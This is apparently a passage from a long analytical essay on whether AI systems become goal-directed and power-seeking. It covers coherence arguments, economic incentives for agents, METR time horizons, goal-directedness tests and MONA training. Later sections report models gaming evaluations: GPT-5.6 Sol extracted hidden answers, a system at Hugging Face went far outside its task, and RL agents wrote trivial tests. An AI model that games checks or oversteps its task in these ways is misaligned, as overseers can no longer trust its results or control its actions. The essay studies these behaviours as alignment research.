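Shah agreed that the second step was the one he had questioned, and that the third made sense, though neither of them knew how strong its effect would be. Grace summarized the result on a page for AI Impacts, and Shah said it looked good to him. Part of the misunderstanding had come from his title, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Rob Bensinger suggested replacing "imply" with "entail", because people often use "imply" to mean "make likely", and the title now uses "entail".

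Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, which Shah's reply to Grace doesn't answer. Grace's argument depends on a system having internal preferences that are separate from its behaviour. But in a footnote, she suggested that such a preference could be something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across many circumstances. Ngo thought this brought back the problem Shah had found, because you would again be inferring the preferences from the behaviour.

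Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and you could prove theorems about health points, but doctors have no such quantity to measure in a patient. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that such a number would greatly help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would not help someone design an artificial liver, which requires knowing what the cells and tissues do. He thought people who design AI using utility functions make the same mistake as someone who designs a liver using health points.

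Ngo's objection weakens the idea that an AI will correct itself much more than the idea that developers will correct it. The company that sells the gym assistant doesn't need a theory of the assistant's preferences. It can see that customers are paying $6 for something worth less than the $5 membership, and it will train the assistant to stop. The most defensible part of Grace's force is therefore economic, and how far it goes depends on what customers will pay for.

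### What customers would pay for

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined those incentives in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world accurate enough to represent what they could gain from having power over people. Focusing on planning avoids the problem with Shah's twitching robot, because a system that acts on plans does more than maximise a utility function fitted to its behaviour afterwards.

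Carlsmith gave three reasons why people might build such planners. Many valuable tasks require making a plan and adjusting it as things change. With the available techniques, a general planner might also be the most efficient way to do work, even work that a narrower system could do in principle. And planning might appear without anyone intending it, because it helps a sophisticated system do what it was trained to do. He put the chance of strong incentives to build such systems at 80%, assuming they became feasible by 2070.

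The second reason is an important addition to Shah's essay. Even if Drexler's bounded services can do everything a single agent can, a company might have to build forty of them and fit them together to do what one trained agent could do tolerably well. The company may choose the agent even if it would have been happy with the services.

Grace returned to the subject in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She accepted that there is money in AI that acts somewhat like an agent, but doubted that economic pressure favours anything as strong as a utility maximiser. Systems can be goal-directed to different degrees, and most paid work seems to need only a weak form. A travel agent pursues a goal when getting you a refund, but also follows office rules, stops at five o'clock and doesn't try to gain control of the airline. Customers have no obvious reason to want software that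 behaves differently in those respects.

She also pointed out that nobody knows how goal-directed a system has to be before it is dangerous, so we don't know whether economic pressure is strong enough to produce dangerous systems. This is a good objection to anyone who infers catastrophe directly from companies wanting agents. The objection is weaker if a little goal-directedness is enough to be dangerous, or if customers pay more for agents that can do longer jobs. An agent that manages a two-year construction project has to pursue the same aim for two years, even if it also follows office rules.

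### Predictors inside agents

By 2023 the most capable AI systems were language models, which got most of their ability from learning to predict text. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thought this changed the old dispute about tools and agents. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) he compared such a model to a forklift, which is much stronger than its driver but doesn't choose where to go. He expected people to build agents on top of these models, but thought most of the intelligence would still come from the predictor.

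If he is right, Branwen's case that acting makes a system more intelligent is weaker, since a company can get the intelligence first and add the acting later. An agent with bad aims would also have less of an advantage, because everyone else could use the same predictor. Branwen's economic argument still holds, however. A predictor that does 95% of an agent's thinking is still part of an agent, and the agent's behavior depends on how the other 5% directs the predictor.

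The forklift comparison also depends on where the AI's ability comes from. *Foom & Doom 2* gives two possible explanations for why an AI would produce a step in a skilful plan, when random outputs would almost never amount to one. The AI may have learned to continue similar plans made by people, or training may have rewarded plans that worked. Comparing the AI to a tool is reasonable if it learned from people's plans. But training that rewards successful plans selects for getting results, and the more of a system's skill comes from such training, the less it resembles a forklift.

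In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without being an agent. One part generates theories that would explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system treats what people write as evidence to explain, and does not learn to imitate or please them. It has no goals in the world, so no such goal should distort its answers.

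The probabilities come from many theories. Suppose a theory with 90% of the weight predicts that a proposed action will do no harm, and one with the other 10% predicts a 5% chance of disaster. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would predict no risk. Averaging over both gives a 0.5% chance of disaster (0.1 × 0.05), which may be far too high for an action that could kill people.

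Bengio and colleagues wanted the Scientist AI to speed up research, including research on whether anyone can build superintelligent agents safely. They also wanted it to act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

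The oldest objection to tool AI also applies to the Scientist AI. Someone could ask it which of a thousand actions is most likely to make them rich, have a program carry out the top answer, and repeat. Tallinn described this loop in 2011, and Branwen's customers, who want results rather than advice, would pay for it. A predictor without goals can't prevent this, and more accurate predictions would make the resulting agent more capable.

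The objection is weaker against the guardrail because the guardrail doesn't require anyone to give up agents, though companies would lose some business. If it wrongly blocks one harmless action in a hundred, an agent that takes 200 actions to finish a job will cause about two false alarms per job, and a person has to sort out each one. Companies under pressure to cut that delay would want to raise the limit. A legal requirement could prevent this, much as Shah had hoped that laws would keep competition from removing people altogether.

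### Training on outcomes

In 2026 the argument about coherence resumed in the comments under Shah's 2018 essay. One commenter thought Shah had missed the point entirely. The commenter argued that grading an AI on later outcomes during training will penalize strategies that run in circles, as natural selection does with animals, and would also remove the odd preferences over whole histories that Shah's proof relies on. The commenter took that year's incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems do pursue outcomes in practice.

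Another commenter answered that someone must first show that outcomes are what matter to the AI, and only then does it follow that a very capable AI will seek power. Shah's point was that people cannot skip the first step. Pointing to how AI is trained is a good way to supply that step, especially now that developers use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. But that is a claim about how people build AI, so anyone who makes it accepts Shah's point.

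The second commenter has the stronger logical argument, but it offers little comfort because developers deliberately do what the missing premise describes. The commenter strongly expected future powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes, and valued Shah's point mainly because it leaves room to look for exceptions.

Those exceptions matter because not every preference about histories is as odd as wanting to go round in circles. One writer who sided with Shah in 2019 gave the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No one could tell whether that had happened just by looking at the state of the world at the end. Wanting to finish a job without deceiving anyone is also a preference about histories, and it is one people would like AI systems to have.

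Training on outcomes can remove that preference too. Suppose an agent that never misleads anyone completes 80% of its tasks, and one that sometimes misleads people completes 85%. If the reward depends only on completion, training favours the second agent. To keep the first, developers have to reward how it does the work, so they need a way to check its conduct as well as its results.

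## The agents built by 2026 and what tests of them show

By late 2026 anyone could use an AI agent for free or for $20 a month. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse browses the web, sends emails and books travel. A quarter of its adopters used it daily, and the most common use was shopping, with an average purchase of more than $200 (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). In its announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", which is nearly word for word Shah's first reason to expect goal-directed AI.

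OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, are always on, and each has its own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). At first, only people paying $100 a month could use them. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers because its models had become cheaper to run (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI said its newer GPT-6.2 Sol cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks, such as finding and booking classes.

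These products fit Branwen's argument that customers want results rather than advice. Meta also wants to automate the customer's side of the sale, and is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. Meta's finance chief expected uneven adoption, since many businesses don't want to give up their contact with customers.

The figures are weaker evidence of what people will pay. Muse is free for ordinary use and expensive to run, and OpenAI reportedly expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. Some of the pressure toward agents therefore comes from companies' bets on future income. Meta plans to earn part of that income by charging businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Such a fee gives a company a reason to train its agent to make sales. Karnofsky's Google Maps example involved no similar incentive to trick users into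 taking a route.

The savings are clearer in software. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in a different programming language, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the work with a team's support. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports his estimate that the work took about $120,000 in AI usage and roughly three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. If that team had been five people costing $200,000 a year each, the rewrite would have cost $1 million to $2 million.

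Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. GitHub's team also moved one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way. People managed the plan for the whole project, and the agents did bounded pieces of it, much as Shah's one-day planner would. A company can apparently use agents to do a year of a team's work without giving any of them a year-long goal.

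### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

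The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

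A one-week horizon means that a person would need a week to do the task. Agents often work much faster, so it does not show that an agent pursued something for a week. When the software project Bun changed programming languages, dozens of agents working in parallel converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. A person also gives the agent its goal, which lasts only until the task ends.

An agent that is always on needn't have long-term goals either. A Dot could answer emails for a year without keeping any goal from one email to the next. But if its owner told it to save $3,000 for a holiday by next summer, it would have to keep that goal for months, perhaps by writing notes to itself. The model and its notes together would then be long-term goal-directed, even if no training task had lasted more than a day. The published figures don't include how many people give such instructions, but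 the most common use, shopping, is over quickly.

### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Developers build these agents by first training a model to predict text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training reduces a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or piece that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 0.11 if it was 0.9. Predicting well over a huge amount of text takes a lot of knowledge about the world, but the penalty does not reward the model for changing the world.

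Developers next train the model to follow instructions and connect it to a program that carries out its commands and returns the results as text. Then they use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. In one common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose it tries eight times to fix a bug, and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. Training makes each success more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failure less likely, in proportion to 0.25. It reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including steps that had no obvious value when the model took them.

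This method drove the gains in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explained that it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

Shah's doubts from January 2019 have proved partly right. He thought standard deep reinforcement learning would not be enough to train an AI chief executive. He was right that the method would not be enough on its own, since today's agents learn a great deal from predicting text before reinforcement learning begins.

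Shah also doubted that a model could learn from fragments of a job and generalise to the whole. That doubt now looks mistaken, since models trained largely on fragments of human writing finish many week-long tasks. Their success also weakens his reason for not expecting a treacherous turn, which was that agents could only repeat what had already worked.

His worry about jobs with slow or unclear results, which include much of a chief executive's work, has held up better. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the group's standard for employees. This gap may close, as the gap in horizon did, but to close it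 developers will need a source of reward other than an automatic check.

Shah also said that whatever replaced standard reinforcement learning might not produce a goal-directed system. The replacement combines prediction, which doesn't aim at results, with reinforcement learning, which does. Only testing can show how goal-directed the combination is.

### How fully models use their abilities

Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, helped to design one such test. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone gives it. A weak model that does its best can score higher than a strong one that doesn't bother. Their measure is

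GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model used everything it had, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It chooses from three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and can measure them as often as it likes. Measurements are typically off by 10% of the block's height, so it helps to measure several times and average the results. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by giving it that job alone and recording its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully during the full task. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, so a model that builds 16 cm when its abilities would allow 17 cm scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

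Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor design. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had chosen, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

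The models ranked in much the same order from task to task, which suggests that the test measures a real property of them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Asking what would produce the tallest tower is a poor way to predict the behavior of a model that measures each block once, so a low score is also evidence against goal-directedness in Shah's original sense.

A model may also score low because its developers trained it to keep its answers short, an aim that would compete with careful measurement. The test covers only the goal in the instructions and would miss any goal the model had picked up in training. It used models from early 2025 and left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the results of their own actions, so it provides little evidence about the agents on sale in December 2026. Everitt and colleagues expected developers to have plenty of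 incentives to make models more goal-directed.

### Noise or a wrong goal

When a model fails, it may be pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or it may just be making a mess. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by running models repeatedly on the same task and splitting their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that is the same every time, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. For squared errors,

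average error = bias² + variance,

and they call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 acts as if it were aiming at 14. Its average squared error is 16, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1.

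Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in every task and frontier model they measured. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others. If the pattern for long tasks continues, an agent that fails at a month-long job would more likely have acted without a consistent plan than have followed a different plan throughout. That would be a serious accident risk if the agent ran a power station, but it differs from the danger that convergent instrumental subgoals create.

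The main criticism is that the measure doesn't capture whether a system has a goal. A weak chess player's results vary widely because of random blunders, but the player wants to win every game. The measure is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If a model's squared bias falls from 9 to 0.5 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.5, its incoherence rises from 10% to 50%, even though its total error is a tenth of what it was and its answers vary less. The results are useful evidence about how current models fail, but weaker evidence about what much more capable models would try to do.

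### Cheating on tasks

Cheating gives more direct evidence that agents pursue something within a task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies instead of solving the problem. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The rate was high enough that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

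In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR thought the prompts used in a test can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. An overall rate also leaves out the most important detail, which is how the cheating is spread across tasks. A model that cheats in 4% of runs might do so occasionally on every task, or almost every time on one task out of 25. The second pattern would look much more like a goal, because you could predict when the model would cheat.

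The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face was a more extreme case. According to OpenAI's own statement, a system under test went far outside its task to score well. Someone could have predicted this better by asking what would raise the score than by only reading the instructions.

This is goal-directed behaviour in Shah's sense, but the goal need not have lasted beyond the test. The same behaviour would have served both a system aiming only for a high score on the test and one with plans for the following year. A system that gave up some of its score for a benefit after the test ended would be better evidence of a lasting goal.

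*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goal may still be helpful because being helpful serves that goal. As systems become more capable, success at a task therefore becomes weaker evidence of why they did it. This is a reason to examine models' internals as well as their behaviour.

### Rewarding one step at a time

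If training on final results encourages cheating, developers could stop letting later results affect the reward for earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, including Shah, proposed this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Like the one-day planner, a MONA agent has no reason of its own to prepare for later steps, and an overseer supplies the foresight.

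At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning counts all the later rewards as well, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, while MONA trains the agent to maximise only

rₜ + vₜ,

where rₜ is the immediate reward and vₜ is the overseer's judgement of how promising the action is for the rest of the task. The overseer has to judge without seeing what the agent's action later leads to. If the overseer waited for the outcome and then approved whatever had worked, the later rewards would come back in through vₜ.

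In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for both steps if the code passed, and it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Its reward rose while its code got worse. Under MONA, another language model judged the quality of the tests, and the reward for writing them did not depend on whether the code later passed. The first model kept writing useful tests, and more of its code was correct.

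For example, suppose that code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests 95% of the time. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they bring more reward. If the overseer rates the thorough tests 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.2, MONA favours the thorough ones. The overseer only has to recognise a good test, and doesn't have to notice that the model is cheating or even know that this form of cheating is possible.

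MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, and an agent might learn to write tests that only look good to the overseer. It also gives up some of the value of reinforcement learning, because it will discourage a move that seems pointless to the overseer but wins the game fifty moves later, which ordinary training can discover. An overseer who shared the judgement of the experts watching AlphaGo's move 37 might well have given that move a low score.

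How much this disadvantages a company depends on the work. Customers who buy software want code that works, so preventing the agent from writing trivial tests improves the product. But a competitor using ordinary training could pull ahead in a field where no overseer would recognise the best strategies in advance. A developer can recover some of the lost performance by making each step longer, for example by rewarding the agent for a day's work instead of an hour's. The agent can then discover better strategies that take a day to work, but also any form of cheating that works within a day.
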